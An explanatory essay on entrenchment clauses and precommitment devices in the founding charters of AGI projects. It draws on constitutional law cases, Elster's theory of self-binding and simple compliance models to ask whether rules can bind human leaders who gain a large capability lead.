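# Entrenchment clauses and precommitment devices in an AGI project's founding charter

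## What is an AGI project's charter, and what does it mean to entrench a rule in it?

An AGI project is an organisation that exists to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the work people do. Its charter is the founding document that sets its purpose, its powers and the rules for changing them. If the project is a private company, the charter is a certificate of incorporation, sometimes with a trust agreement. A state programme's charter is a statute, and an international body's is a treaty. Entrenching a rule in the charter means making it harder to change than an ordinary rule.

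Entrenchment can bind the founders' successors or the founders themselves. When it binds the founders, it is a form of precommitment, a step that removes or penalises an option one expects to be tempted by later. National constitutions and company charters contain plenty of both kinds. An AGI project adds an unusual difficulty, because its leadership (whoever directs it day to day) might one day hold far more power than anyone who could enforce the charter. It is unclear whether rules that founders fix while the project is weak can still bind its leaders once it is far ahead of everyone else.

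### Charters that exist and charters on paper

The OpenAI Charter, published in 2018, states the company's mission, to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and four groups of principles. In it, OpenAI commits to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power" and to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. Despite its name, the Charter works as a public pledge. OpenAI introduces it as a reflection of its strategy, and the text neither sets out an amendment procedure nor stops the company from rewriting it.

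Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that Delaware law requires to weigh a stated public purpose against its stockholders' financial interests. That purpose, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". Anthropic's structure also lets a trust with no financial stake elect most of the board. Willison (2026), a software developer who read the certificates Anthropic filed in Delaware, found that the 2021 version referred to AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement" and that later versions replaced those words with its long-term benefit. Both wordings are benign, but the edit shows that the purpose clause was open to revision in the company's early years.

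Other charters exist only as proposals. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes a listed company, "AGI Corp", whose shares people and governments around the world could buy. Its charter would provide stronger oversight than large companies usually have, for instance through a board that meets more often and has its own resources. Share classes could carry different numbers of votes (for illustration, 1, 10 and 1,000 per share), and only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI might be able to buy the classes with more votes. Bostrom also wants the host government to pledge, in law or treaty, not to nationalise the company or tax it punitively. Entrenchment can therefore constrain both the project's leaders and a state that might seize the project from them.

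In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers a case where the US government takes over AGI development. An act of Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with legal authority to approve or forbid training a model at a new scale of computing power. Reversible decisions would need a simple majority, and more serious ones a supermajority. The board is partly modeled on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board but would have more power, because the Department of Energy must respond to that board's recommendations but may reject them.

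The fullest draft charter for an international body is the plain-English treaty in the appendix to *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note by the philosopher William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought. MacAskill calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. It would aim to develop advanced AI "for the benefit of all humanity" and to prevent destructive or destabilising uses of it. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make it more likely that China joins later. Other countries and very large companies could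 buy in, but the companies would get no votes.

The members would agree not to train the most advanced models outside the project, and the project would hire one or more existing companies to do the work. Non-member countries that also refrained from training such models would get a share of the profits, some access to the AI, and a promise that nobody would use it to violate their sovereignty. The United States would hold a majority of votes on everyday matters, but a few major decisions would need wider agreement. MacAskill offers this tentatively, as work in progress that he does not plan to continue, and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

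These documents define AGI differently. OpenAI means systems that beat humans at "most economically valuable work". The draft treaty sets a higher bar, requiring systems that can do essentially all such work more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. The difference hardly matters in a mission statement, but it would matter a great deal in a clause that takes effect on the day AGI arrives. The draft treaty would, if necessary, have an expert committee determine that date.

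### What makes a rule entrenched

*Entrenching and Undercutting* (Perry, 2015) summarises an account by the legal scholar Nick Barber that starts from default rules, the ordinary procedures by which institutions change the laws in their charge. For example, a legislature passes a bill by simple majority, and a company's board adopts a resolution. On Barber's account, entrenchment means that the institution must use a special and more arduous process instead. The defaults presumably exist for good reasons, so anyone who departs from them should explain why.

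A rule can therefore be entrenched against one party but not another, so it is useful to ask whom each clause in a charter binds. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of very large models to report safety tests to the government. The companies had no power to change the order, but President Trump revoked it on his own authority in January 2025. If an act of Congress set up Hastings-Woodhouse's board, neither the project's leadership nor a president acting alone could undo it, but Congress could still repeal it like any other statute.

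The main forms of entrenchment differ in what they demand of a person who wants the rule changed.

| Form | What someone who wants the rule changed has to do |
| --- | --- |
| Unamendable clause (or eternity clause): the charter's amendment procedure may not touch it | Replace the whole charter, break it openly, or get its interpreters to read the clause differently |
| Supermajority: a change needs well over half the votes, often two-thirds or three-quarters | Win over some of the people who oppose the change |
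| Waiting period: time has to pass between proposal and effect, or between two votes | Keep a majority together, in plain view, until the time is up |
| Outside consent: a body that the leadership does not control has to agree | Persuade that body, or gain control over who sits on it |
| Expiry (sunset clause): a power ends on a set date unless someone renews it | To end the power, wait; to keep it, win a renewal |
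| Trigger clause: a rule starts or stops when a stated event occurs | Bring the event about, prevent it, or dispute that it has happened |
| Technical lock: hardware or encryption blocks the forbidden act | Get the keys from enough of the people who hold them, or defeat the engineering |

Real charters combine supermajorities with outside consent. Article V of the US Constitution requires an amendment to win two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then ratification by three-quarters of the states, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Constitutionalism*. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, as it stood in October 2026, required a supermajority of several classes of shareholder and the consent of the trust itself to convert the trust's special stock into common stock.

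The draft treaty for "Intelsat for AGI" has a built-in expiry, since it is an interim arrangement and members would have to settle a definitive version within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. MacAskill's note, though not the treaty text in its appendix, also proposes technical locks, namely kill switches for the data centres and, if the engineering allows, model weights split among the founding members. (The weights are the numbers a trained AI consists of, and whoever holds them all can run the system.) One of the notes in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes a trigger under which the United States would pause frontier development for a month and convene other countries to draft treaties when AI crosses defined capability thresholds. Companies have a voluntary version of this device, the "if-then commitment", in which a developer promises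 to have certain safeguards in place if a test finds a dangerous capability. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that, apart from the burden of testing, such a commitment need not slow anyone down until the condition is met.

Technical locks differ somewhat from the other devices. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure rivals about its AI, distinguishes measures that leave a party worse off if it breaks a promise from "foreclosure guarantees", which make breaking the promise very difficult or impossible. Voting thresholds, waiting periods and consent rules are all of the first kind. They work as long as somebody treats an irregular vote as invalid.

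A rule can be much weaker than it looks for two reasons. First, the amendment procedure itself may be unprotected. A two-thirds threshold does little if a simple majority can first vote to lower it. *Why Entrench Formal Amendment Rules* notes that the constitutional scholar Akhil Amar gives these rules "unsurpassed importance" because they set the conditions for displacing all the others. Second, the rule may be open to reinterpretation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, constitutional theorists still dispute whether a constitution's meaning is fixed by its framers or develops with a society's values. Whoever settles that dispute for a project's charter can change what a clause requires without changing its wording.

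### The timing problem

A young AGI project depends on investors, chips, electricity, government permission, and skilled staff who can resign. The "Intelsat for AGI" note says that if the United States tried to build AGI alone, allied countries could threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips, forbid their citizens to work on American projects, or close their markets to American AI. Some of these threats sound far-fetched today, as the note acknowledges, but the project has reason to accept limits while others can make such threats.

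A capability gap is a lead in AI capability large enough that outsiders lose much of their power to resist or punish the project. The lead might grow by itself, since more capable AI can speed up work on the next generation. Resignations would then threaten the project less if its AI did the research, and it would need investors less if its AI earned enough money. In the extreme case, called a decisive strategic advantage, the leader could dominate all its rivals combined. Patell and Guest define this as an ability to get one's way across every lever of power and to keep that position indefinitely.

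They also doubt that such an advantage is possible, because the leader would have to reduce the harm from a retaliatory strike to something it could bear, and demanding technical conditions would have to hold. For a charter, though, a much smaller advantage would be enough to cause trouble, since it could leave the project's own overseers powerless without upsetting the balance between great powers. Rivals with nuclear weapons may be able to deter the state that hosts a project, but that doesn't help a board member who wants to dismiss the project's chief executive.

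So founders have to write the rules while outsiders can still push back, and the rules have to hold after outsiders no longer can. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a reason to act early, because some solutions are available only while everyone remains behind a "veil of ignorance" about who will gain power after AGI. A country or company that might lose has reason to sign limits on the winner. Once the winner is known, it no longer has that reason. This is a good argument for why the parties would sign, but it doesn't explain why the winner would keep complying.

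The political will for strong rules may also come late. According to the "Intelsat for AGI" note, governments would be more willing to create an international project if American leaders expected an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves AI very fast. The note considers it more likely that those leaders will think AI matters about as much as electricity did. If that is right, founders may have only a short time when enough people take the danger seriously and outsiders still have bargaining power.

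### Reasons to entrench, and reasons for caution

The main reason to entrench a rule is that leaders' incentives change as they gain power. Patell and Guest split this into two problems. They write about the United States and its adversaries, but their reasoning also applies to a project and the people it has made promises to.

They call one the power shift problem. A penalty that deters today may not deter later, because the gain from breaking the promise has grown. If AI brings massive economic growth, a fine that looks enormous now could become trivial. They call the other the type shift problem. Standard models of credible promises assume that each party has a fixed character, which others try to infer from its conduct. But organisations change their personnel, and people change their aims, perhaps most of all when dominance comes within reach. So even founders who trust themselves have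 reason to bind whoever will hold their posts in ten years, including themselves. This holds even if later leaders are not wicked, as long as they differ from the founders in ways the founders cannot foresee. The argument is theoretical, since nobody has yet held a lead of this size.

Entrenchment is also useful when a project is founded. The "Intelsat for AGI" note predicts that countries joining a coalition will demand checks and balances, because each fears that the others will disempower it. A promise that the leadership could later cancel would not reassure them.

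The main argument against entrenchment is that founders know least about the situation they are making rules for. Suber's *Amendment* (1999) describes the general dilemma for national constitutions. If nobody can lawfully change the fundamental law, it stops fitting the circumstances and the risk of revolution grows, but if change is too easy, a passing majority can abolish basic institutions. AGI makes the first problem worse. Bostrom finds it very hard to imagine what good governance would look like in a world that people share with many kinds of digital minds, and he proposes open global investment only for the stage before superintelligence. By the time a better system is needed, leaders may have far better advisers, some of them AIs. MacAskill likewise wants an international project to avoid locking in major decisions where it can.

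Founders are as likely to make small technical errors as large philosophical ones. Biden's order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations; the draft treaty of 2026 uses 10^27 and lets the organisation change the threshold as algorithms improve. Founders who had entrenched the older figure would by now be regulating the wrong models. Altman (2026) describes a similar misjudgement in *Our principles*, recalling that OpenAI was once nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and calling the worry misplaced in retrospect.

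Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, concludes that the company should keep its principles open to change rather than entrench them. Under "Adaptability", one of its five new principles, OpenAI is ready to update its positions as it learns and promises to be open about when, how and why its operating principles change. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) observes that AGI, the central concern of the 2018 Charter, has already become one part of a wider rollout of AI.

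Founders' ignorance is a good reason to let somebody revise the rules, but it doesn't justify giving that power to the leadership the rules are supposed to restrain. OpenAI's 2026 principles let the company decide for itself when they should change. Requiring outside consent at least partly addresses both worries, since the rule can still change but the leadership cannot change it alone.

The two arguments also apply to different clauses. *Democratic revisability and the legitimacy of constitutional entrenchments*, which is about national constitutions, argues that entrenching economic policy or cultural traditions is more problematic than entrenching guarantees of the democratic process and of respect for individuals. By the same reasoning, a computing threshold is a poor choice for entrenchment, because new algorithms can make it obsolete within a year or two. A rule about who may dismiss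 the head of the project is a much better choice, because it goes out of date slowly and is the rule that a leader who has pulled far ahead would most want to remove.

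## Can an institution bind itself?

An institution that can write a rule can usually delete it, so it is hard to see how it could limit itself. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that it couldn't, because whoever can bind can also release, so a person "bound to himself only" is not bound. The *Odyssey* contains a famous counterexample. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He stops his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tighten the ropes if he begs to be let go. This works only because other people control the ropes.

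### Elster's theory of self-binding

The social theorist Jon Elster used this story as his model of precommitment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). His definition has five conditions:

- The person acts now in order to make some particular later decision more likely.
- The act has to do more than add to their later options.
- The act has to set off a causal process in the outside world. A private resolution doesn't count.
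- Binding oneself now has to be easier than resisting the temptation later.
- It has to be something the person does, as opposed to something they fail to do.

Verbeek (2007) defines commitment more strictly, saying that a person commits herself if her act leaves her with only some of the alternatives she would otherwise have had. Verbeek also explains that Elster doesn't trust willpower because he holds that people prefer whatever they choose, so they cannot choose against their own preferences. On this view, if Ulysses wants to steer for the rocks once he hears the song, he will, however firmly he resolved not to.

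By this standard a mission statement binds nobody, because it leaves every option open. The fourth condition is more encouraging for the founders of an AGI project, because they sacrifice very little by giving up the power to dominate other people before they have it.

Ulysses binds himself against passion, because he expects to lose his judgment for an hour and then recover it. Other people bind themselves because they fear a lasting change in their preferences. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and intends to give them to the peasants. The socialist suspects that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away. He can revoke it only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. Founders who promise to share the gains from AGI are in much the same position.

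People also bind themselves in order to change what others do. Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), pointed out that a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom of action. An army that burns the bridge behind it makes its refusal to retreat believable. Schelling also observed that companies benefit from being open to lawsuits, since few people would lend to a company they could not sue.

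Elster later changed his mind about how far any of this applies to politics. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he credits a remark by the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip that people in politics only ever try to tie other people's hands, never their own. Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than the view that constitution-making is essentially self-binding; even Ulysses constrained his rowers, by putting wax in their ears, as well as himself.

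The older view appears in Spinoza, whom a later chapter of *Ulysses Unbound* quotes comparing constitutions with individual precommitment. His example was the Persians, who worshipped their kings as gods, though even the kings could not repeal an established law. Spinoza's source is the sixth chapter of the Book of Daniel, in which King Darius signs a decree that his officials have designed to trap Daniel, and can't withdraw it when he sees what it does. The story fits Seip's remark better than Spinoza's argument, because the officials bound the king.

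Charters for AGI projects probably mix self-binding with limits on others. The countries in MacAskill's draft treaty, for example, would each accept limits on themselves mainly to get limits on the others. Such a bargain is legitimate, and it has an advantage over pure self-binding because each party has a reason to watch the rest. But founders' claims to be tying their own hands deserve some suspicion, since a clause may mainly bind someone else.

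### Promises that stop being worth keeping

Someone with stable preferences and good self-control may still need to bind themselves. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can announce the best possible plan, learn nothing new, keep the same goals, and still find it best to abandon the plan when the time comes. Economists call this time inconsistency. In one of their examples, a government that doesn't want houses on a flood plain announces that it won't build dams to protect them. Once the houses are there, however, the dams are worth the cost. People foresee this and build the houses. The Nobel Prize committee's account (2004) gives tax rates and monetary policy as other examples.

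Suppose an AGI project needs chips worth 100 from a partner country and promises the partner half of its earnings in return. If the project earns 300 with the chips and keeps its promise, each side receives 150, and the partner is 50 better off than if it had kept its chips. But once the project has the chips, it could keep all 300. If the partner expects this, it won't send the chips, and the project will earn nothing. The project would then be 150 better off if it were unable to break its promise.

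A penalty can do the job. Breaking the promise is worth 150 to the project, so a certain penalty of 200 is enough to prevent it. Now suppose that the project pulls far ahead and earns 3,000. Breaking the promise is worth 1,500, and the penalty of 200 is far too small. If the lead also means that outsiders manage to impose the penalty only half the time, it would have to exceed 3,000 to work. In general, a project that has promised a share *s* of its earnings *V* has reason to keep its word only if

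*q* × *P* > *s* × *V*

where *P* is the penalty and *q* is the chance that anyone can impose it. A rule that meets this condition is self-enforcing, at least against leaders who care only about the earnings.

A capability gap raises the gain from breaking the commitment (*V*) and lowers the chance that the penalty is collected (*q*). Founders can deal with the rise in *V* by setting the penalty as a fraction of earnings, so that it grows with the project, but they can't fix *q* through drafting because it depends on whether somebody outside is strong enough to collect.

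The partner can also do this calculation in advance. If it thinks there is a probability *p* that the project will pull far ahead and then pay it nothing, it expects to receive 150 × (1 − *p*) for chips worth 100, so it will refuse to take part once *p* is above one third. A weak penalty can therefore ruin the project's prospects before anyone has broken a promise.

### Can a lawmaker limit its own power?

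Lawyers have argued about Hobbes's problem mostly by asking whether a parliament that can make any law can make one it can't repeal. Suber's *Self-Application* explains the answer of the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who distinguished two kinds of unlimited power. "Continuing" power is unlimited at every moment, so the parliament can never give any of it away. "Self-embracing" power extends to itself, so the parliament can use it to limit itself permanently. Suber's example of self-embracing power is Shakespeare's Richard II, who gives up his crown and thinks that nobody else could have taken it.

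We can't determine by logic which kind of power a given institution has. The orthodox British view is that Parliament has continuing power. Ekins says in *Legislative Freedom in the United Kingdom* that Parliament may enact any law except one that binds its successors. In 2016, Parliament declared that the Scottish Parliament was permanent and was not to be abolished without a referendum in Scotland. Ekins considers this a serious political commitment with no legal force, so abolishing the Scottish Parliament without a referendum would be unconstitutional but lawful.

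A very similar rule did have legal force in New South Wales. In 1929 the state's legislature added section 7A to its constitution, which barred any bill to abolish the upper house from being presented for royal assent until voters had approved it in a referendum. The same requirement applied to any bill repealing section 7A. Late in 1930 the government got two bills through both houses without a referendum, one to repeal section 7A and one to abolish the upper house. Members of the upper house sued. The state's Supreme Court blocked the bills, the High Court of Australia agreed by three votes to two, and the Privy Council in London upheld the decision in *Attorney-General for New South Wales and Others v. Trethowan and Others* (1932).

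The judges relied on an 1865 Act of the British Parliament. It gave colonial legislatures full power to make laws about their own constitution and procedure, provided that they passed those laws in whatever "manner and form" the law then in force required. Section 7A was a law in force, so the legislature had to follow it. The New South Wales legislature could therefore bind itself only because a superior legislature required it to follow its own procedures and courts were willing to enforce them.

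The same judgment describes an earlier entrenchment clause that failed. The colony's constitution of 1855 required special majorities to alter the upper house, but the legislature had authority to repeal that requirement and did so in 1857. Section 7A was binding because its restrictions also applied to its own repeal.

One of the Australian judges, George Rich, also argued that section 7A had added the voters to the legislature for this one purpose (High Court of Australia, 1931). On this view, the two houses alone were no longer the whole legislature, and the legislature hadn't limited its power at all. This is an attractive way to think about outside consent in a project's charter, because the problem with a board that amends the rules without the required consent is then less that it exceeds its power than that it isn't the body that has the power.

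*Jackson and others v. Her Majesty's Attorney General* (2005) raised the reverse question of whether a body can use a limited power to loosen its limits. The Parliament Act 1911 let the House of Commons pass most bills without the consent of the House of Lords if it passed them in three successive sessions over at least two years. In 1949 the Commons used this procedure to shorten the procedure itself to two sessions and one year. It later used the shortened version to ban fox-hunting. Hunting supporters argued in *Jackson*, before the House of Lords, that a body can't enlarge a power that somebody else gave it unless the grant expressly allows it to.

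Nine judges unanimously rejected the argument. Lord Bingham reasoned that the 1911 Act covered "any" public bill, with a few stated exceptions, and that changing the procedure was not among them. According to a UK House of Lords Library summary, the judges disagreed about one of those exceptions, which bars the Commons alone from extending the life of a parliament beyond five years. Lord Bingham thought that the Commons alone could, in principle, delete that exception and then pass the extension. Lord Nicholls, with whom Lords Hope and Carswell agreed, thought that a ban on doing something must also ban doing it in two steps. Two others declined to settle the point.

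If an AGI project's charter bars the leadership from, say, extending its own term, the founders should add a sentence barring the leadership from deleting that rule. Otherwise, a court may have to decide whether the leadership can delete it.

### Ross's paradox

There is an objection that even a well-drafted amendment rule can't lawfully change itself. The Danish jurist Alf Ross gave the argument, and Suber sets it out as an inference. Suppose that a charter accepts an amendment as valid if and only if three-quarters of the members ratify it. Three-quarters of them ratify a new rule, under which two-thirds is enough. The argument for the new rule's validity then runs as follows:

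1. An amendment is valid if and only if three-quarters ratify it.
2. Three-quarters have ratified the new rule.
3. So the new rule is valid, which means that an amendment is valid if and only if two-thirds ratify it.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, and an inference is invalid if its premises are consistent and its conclusion contradicts one of them. If that's right, nobody can lawfully change the amendment rule by using it.

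Ross argued that the new rule gets its authority from the old one, so the old one has to appear in the argument that validates it, even if the two rules are never in force at the same time. To resolve the problem, he posited an unwritten higher norm under which people must obey the authority that the amendment clause sets up until that authority names a successor.

Ross also thought that a rule can't meaningfully refer to itself. Hart replied that a clause like "Nothing in this section shall be amended, including this section" refers to other things as well, so it has a definite meaning. Ross weakened his position in response, and Suber considers Hart clearly right.

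Suber concedes that Ross has a strong case about the contradiction but argues that it makes no legal difference. Forty-seven American states have changed their constitutional amendment rules by using them, and no court has struck down such a change. Suber holds that law is whatever people accept as law, and people accept these changes.

I​t seems to me that Suber's answer is the best one, and it is not entirely comforting.

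If an amendment rule has authority because people accept it, then leaders who got everyone whose acceptance counts to accept an amendment that broke the rule would have changed the charter.

### Should founders be allowed to entrench by simple majority?

Even if an institution can entrench its rules, perhaps it shouldn't. American law traditionally holds that one legislature may not bind the next. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) argues for dropping that principle. Its example is a statute that bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds majority to repeal the ban. As with any unprotected threshold, a later majority could repeal the requirement first, and a second clause added to protect it could be repealed in the same way. The paper's solution is a single clause that protects both the ban and itself.

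Posner and Vermeule see several benefits in entrenchment. Lenders may charge a government less if a future government needs a supermajority to repudiate the debt. Members of Congress who agree that some military bases should close, but who expect to give in to voters at home, can hand the choice to a commission. Posner and Vermeule also point out that nobody objects to sunset clauses, though these also control later legislatures by ending a law if the later legislature does nothing.

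Posner and Vermeule's account is less reassuring about evasion. The later majority could define modern bicycles as "shmicycles", order the police to ignore cyclists, or close the park and reopen it as a recreational area. They reply that courts deal with such tricks all the time, for example in tax law. That is fair, but it assumes a capable interpreter with no stake in the answer. They also claim only that a legislature acts illegally if it ignores an entrenched statute, and take no position on whether courts should enforce one, but an AGI project's overseers would need enforcement too.

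Rappaport and McGinnis argue in *Symmetric Entrenchment* (2003) that entrenchment by ordinary statute would in effect let a simple majority amend the Constitution. They would generally accept an entrenched rule only if it passed by the same supermajority that its repeal would require. The higher bar should produce better rules, which makes up for the danger of being stuck with them. Without that requirement, a legislature could entrench its current preferences by simple majority.

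The symmetry principle is sensible for charters, but it works less well for a small group of founders. Five people who started a company together may agree on almost anything, so their unanimity is poor evidence that a rule is good. Symmetry would mean more if investors, staff or partner governments also had to approve the rule at the start.

An institution can also entrench something by means other than formal rules. Levinson and Sachs (2015) discuss gerrymandering, the admission of new states, and the transfer of decisions to courts and international bodies. A project's leaders could do much the same by choosing who receives voting shares.

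### Who holds the rope?

In every case so far, the binding worked when someone else could refuse to go along when the bound party changed its mind. Who can refuse depends on who is binding whom.

Founders have the hardest time binding themselves. The adambrown.info notes on political theorist Stephen Holmes's *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* attribute this to a lack of enforcement. OpenAI, for example, can rewrite the pledges in its own 2018 Charter. Founders can do better by following Parfit's nobleman and giving somebody else a veto over changes, preferably somebody who won't profit from lifting the rule.

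The person with the veto then has a difficult judgment to make, because founders who want to relax a rule may have learned something, as OpenAI did when it stopped worrying about GPT-2, or they may be giving in to the temptation the rule was meant to guard against. Pelc (2026), in an essay also called *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, the one who gave the order or the one begging them to cancel it. Ulysses made this easy for his crew by telling them beforehand which orders to ignore. Founders could likewise write down which reasons for relaxing a rule should count and which, probably including "We are about to win," should not.

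Binding successors is easier in one respect, because the founders may no longer be around to release them from the rule. Germany's constitution-makers bound their successors in 1949 by putting certain principles beyond amendment. But successors never agreed to the rule, and they may reject it for respectable reasons. *Constitutional Precommitment* (2009) responds to the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron on this problem and revises the Ulysses model to allow for disagreement. A later board may disagree with the founders for reasons other than a desire for power, so whoever enforces the rule, whether a court or a trustee, needs the authority to refuse people who sincerely think they are right.

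A board can bind its managers without paradox, because the managers are different people whom it can dismiss. In practice, though, they may evade its rules. If they need approval to "deploy" a model, they may describe a wide release as internal testing, which is the shmicycle trick again. The board can also change its mind, and managers will press it to. A board that expects to give in could pass the decision to a separate safety committee, much as Congress did with military base closures, but then someone outside the board has to stop it from abolishing the committee.

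A state can enforce a contractor's commitments through courts, police and the power to withhold money, so it is the strongest of the four enforcers while the contractor is replaceable. The contractor also needs protection from the state, which can change the law. Posner and Vermeule mention *United States v. Winstar* (1996), in which the Supreme Court held that the government had breached its contracts with financial institutions. A court can therefore enforce a state's promises, at least when the remedy is money.

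The state has less control over a contractor if only that contractor can build the most advanced AI, and even less if officials need its AI to check whether the contractor is complying. Hiring two companies, which MacAskill's draft treaty allows, would preserve the threat of replacing either one, but it might also start a race between them.

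## When do written rules hold against powerful leaders?

If a charter holds only when others can refuse to go along with a breach, we still need to explain why they would refuse and why powerful leaders would care. Like others who drafted the US Constitution, James Madison had this worry. In *Federalist No. 48* (1788), he asked whether it was enough to mark the limits of each branch of government precisely and trust "these parchment barriers" against "the encroaching spirit of power". He concluded that limits on paper could not by themselves keep one branch from gathering all the powers of government. He feared the legislature most, partly because it influenced the pay of the people who ran the other branches. This suggests that an AGI project's leaders shouldn't set their overseers' salaries.

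Madison gave a bleaker example later that year, writing to Thomas Jefferson that if a rebellion alarmed the public as well as the government, no written prohibition on earth would stop them from suspending habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention. Abraham Lincoln suspended it during the Civil War.

Madison's alternative was to divide power among officials who would each have the means and a personal motive to resist the others. In *Parchment and Politics*, the legal scholar Daryl Levinson (2011) identifies two conditions for this to work. The people who receive power must have an interest in upholding the rule they are supposed to protect, and the arrangement that gives them power must itself be hard to undo. Anthropic's trust is a Madisonian device. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they have no reason to relax a safety rule for profit, but they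 may also have less reason to fight for one.

Levinson objects that Madison never explained how to meet the second condition. A majority that can ignore a ban on a policy can presumably also ignore the rule that sends the policy to a court. Judges have no army, so naming them as the enforcers doesn't explain why anyone would obey them.

### Why people keep rules that they could break

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the policing of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. A ruler can usually survive the anger of one citizen, but may not survive if many withdraw their support together, so each citizen's best choice depends on what the others will do. On this account, democracy is stable when its limits are self-enforcing, meaning that officials find it in their own interest to respect them.

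Suppose a project's leaders break its charter, and the engineers could stop them by striking. Each engineer gains 5 by joining a successful strike, loses 10 by striking when too few others do, and gets 0 if she doesn't strike. If she thinks enough others will join with probability *r*, her expected gain from striking is 5*r* − 10(1 − *r*), which is positive only if *r* is above two thirds. If all the engineers put *r* at 60%, nobody strikes and the leaders get away with something every engineer opposed, whereas at 70% they all strike.

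A written rule can help people resist a leader who breaks it, because it shows everyone at once what counts as a breach. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, call the text a focal point for enforcement and argue that it works best if people understand and respect it. They compare the citizens' position to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. But a focal point is little help in a true prisoner's dilemma. An engineer who would benefit from a strike without joining it may leave the risk to her colleagues, even when she is sure they will go ahead. A clear charter helps people who are willing to act if others do, but founders need some other way to motivate the rest, such as paying staff who resign over a breach.

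Leaders can also choose breaches that split the people who might act together against them. For example, a leadership could cancel payments to foreign partners and double its engineers' salaries. Weingast stresses that citizens' positions are asymmetric, which makes it difficult for them to coordinate on their own.

Levinson also gives reasons why the losers under a rule may accept it. They may value having a settled way to make decisions more than getting their way, especially if the alternative is civil war. They may hope to win next time and want the other side to accept that result. They have often invested in the existing arrangement, as political parties do when they organise around an electoral system. Some rules also create groups that defend them. Social Security, the American state pension, is well entrenched in practice because its large constituency will resist cuts, although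 Congress could change it by ordinary statute. Levinson concludes that formal entrenchment is neither necessary nor sufficient for a rule to last.

The legal scholar Josh Chafetz replies that this leaves out morality, because people may feel obliged to accept their community's decisions. Founders would do well to choose leaders who feel that way. This safeguard is incomplete, though, because a conscientious leader may think something else matters more. Levinson's example is Lincoln, who put saving the Union ahead of the constitutional limits on his office, a choice many people still endorse.

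### The compliance condition

A leader who is considering whether to break a rule has three quantities to weigh:

- *G* is the gain from breaking the rule, compared with keeping it.
- *p* is the chance that others act together in response.
- *C* is the cost that they can then impose.

The leader pays *C* with probability *p* and otherwise pays nothing, so the breach costs *p* × *C* on average. A leader who cares only about these amounts complies when

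*p* × *C* ≥ *G*

This condition has the same form as the one for the chip deal, with *p* in place of *q*, *C* in place of the penalty *P*, and *G* in place of the partner's share of the earnings. Here, though, the penalty depends on many people acting together.

Suppose that breaking a rule would gain the leadership 20, and that staff, investors and the host government could together do 100 in damage in response. If the chance that they act together is 0.5, the expected damage is 50, so the leadership keeps the rule. Now suppose the project pulls far ahead. The gain rises to 60 because whatever the rule forbids is now worth more. The damage these groups could do falls to 30 because the project no longer needs investors and can replace most of its staff. The expected damage is now 0.5 × 30 = 15, so the leadership breaks the rule.

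Either change alone would have broken the rule. If the gain had stayed at 20, the average damage of 15 would still have been too low, and if the damage had stayed at 100, the average of 50 would have fallen short of the gain of 60. With both changes, the rule fails even if everyone is certain to act, because the damage of 30 is less than the gain of 60. Once *C* has dropped below *G*, founders cannot save the rule by raising *p*.

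The kinds of clause that founders might write affect different terms.

| Kind of clause | Term | How it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bright-line rule, such as a date, a number or a named office | *p* | Everyone can recognise a breach without an expert |
| Duty to publish, or to notify outsiders | *p* | More people learn of a breach while they can still act |
| Supermajority or waiting period | *p* | The leadership has to seek votes or wait in public, so opponents have time to organise |
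| Consent of an outside body | *p*, and sometimes *C* | A refusal alerts everyone else, and it hurts more if the body controls something the project needs |
| Forfeit, such as a deposit or a partner's right to withhold chips | *C* | The breach triggers a loss |
| Cap on what an office-holder can take, or a safe way out of office | *G* | The leader gives up less by complying |
| Technical lock | *G* | The leadership must defeat the engineering before it gains anything |

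Clauses that lower *G* get less attention than they deserve. Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to obey a term limit that lets them run again after a break, because they lose less by leaving office. They add that opponents can grow stronger during the break. For an AGI project, the break would have to be short enough for the leader to accept and long enough for the successor to take real control. If AI is advancing quickly, it isn't obvious that any length would do both.

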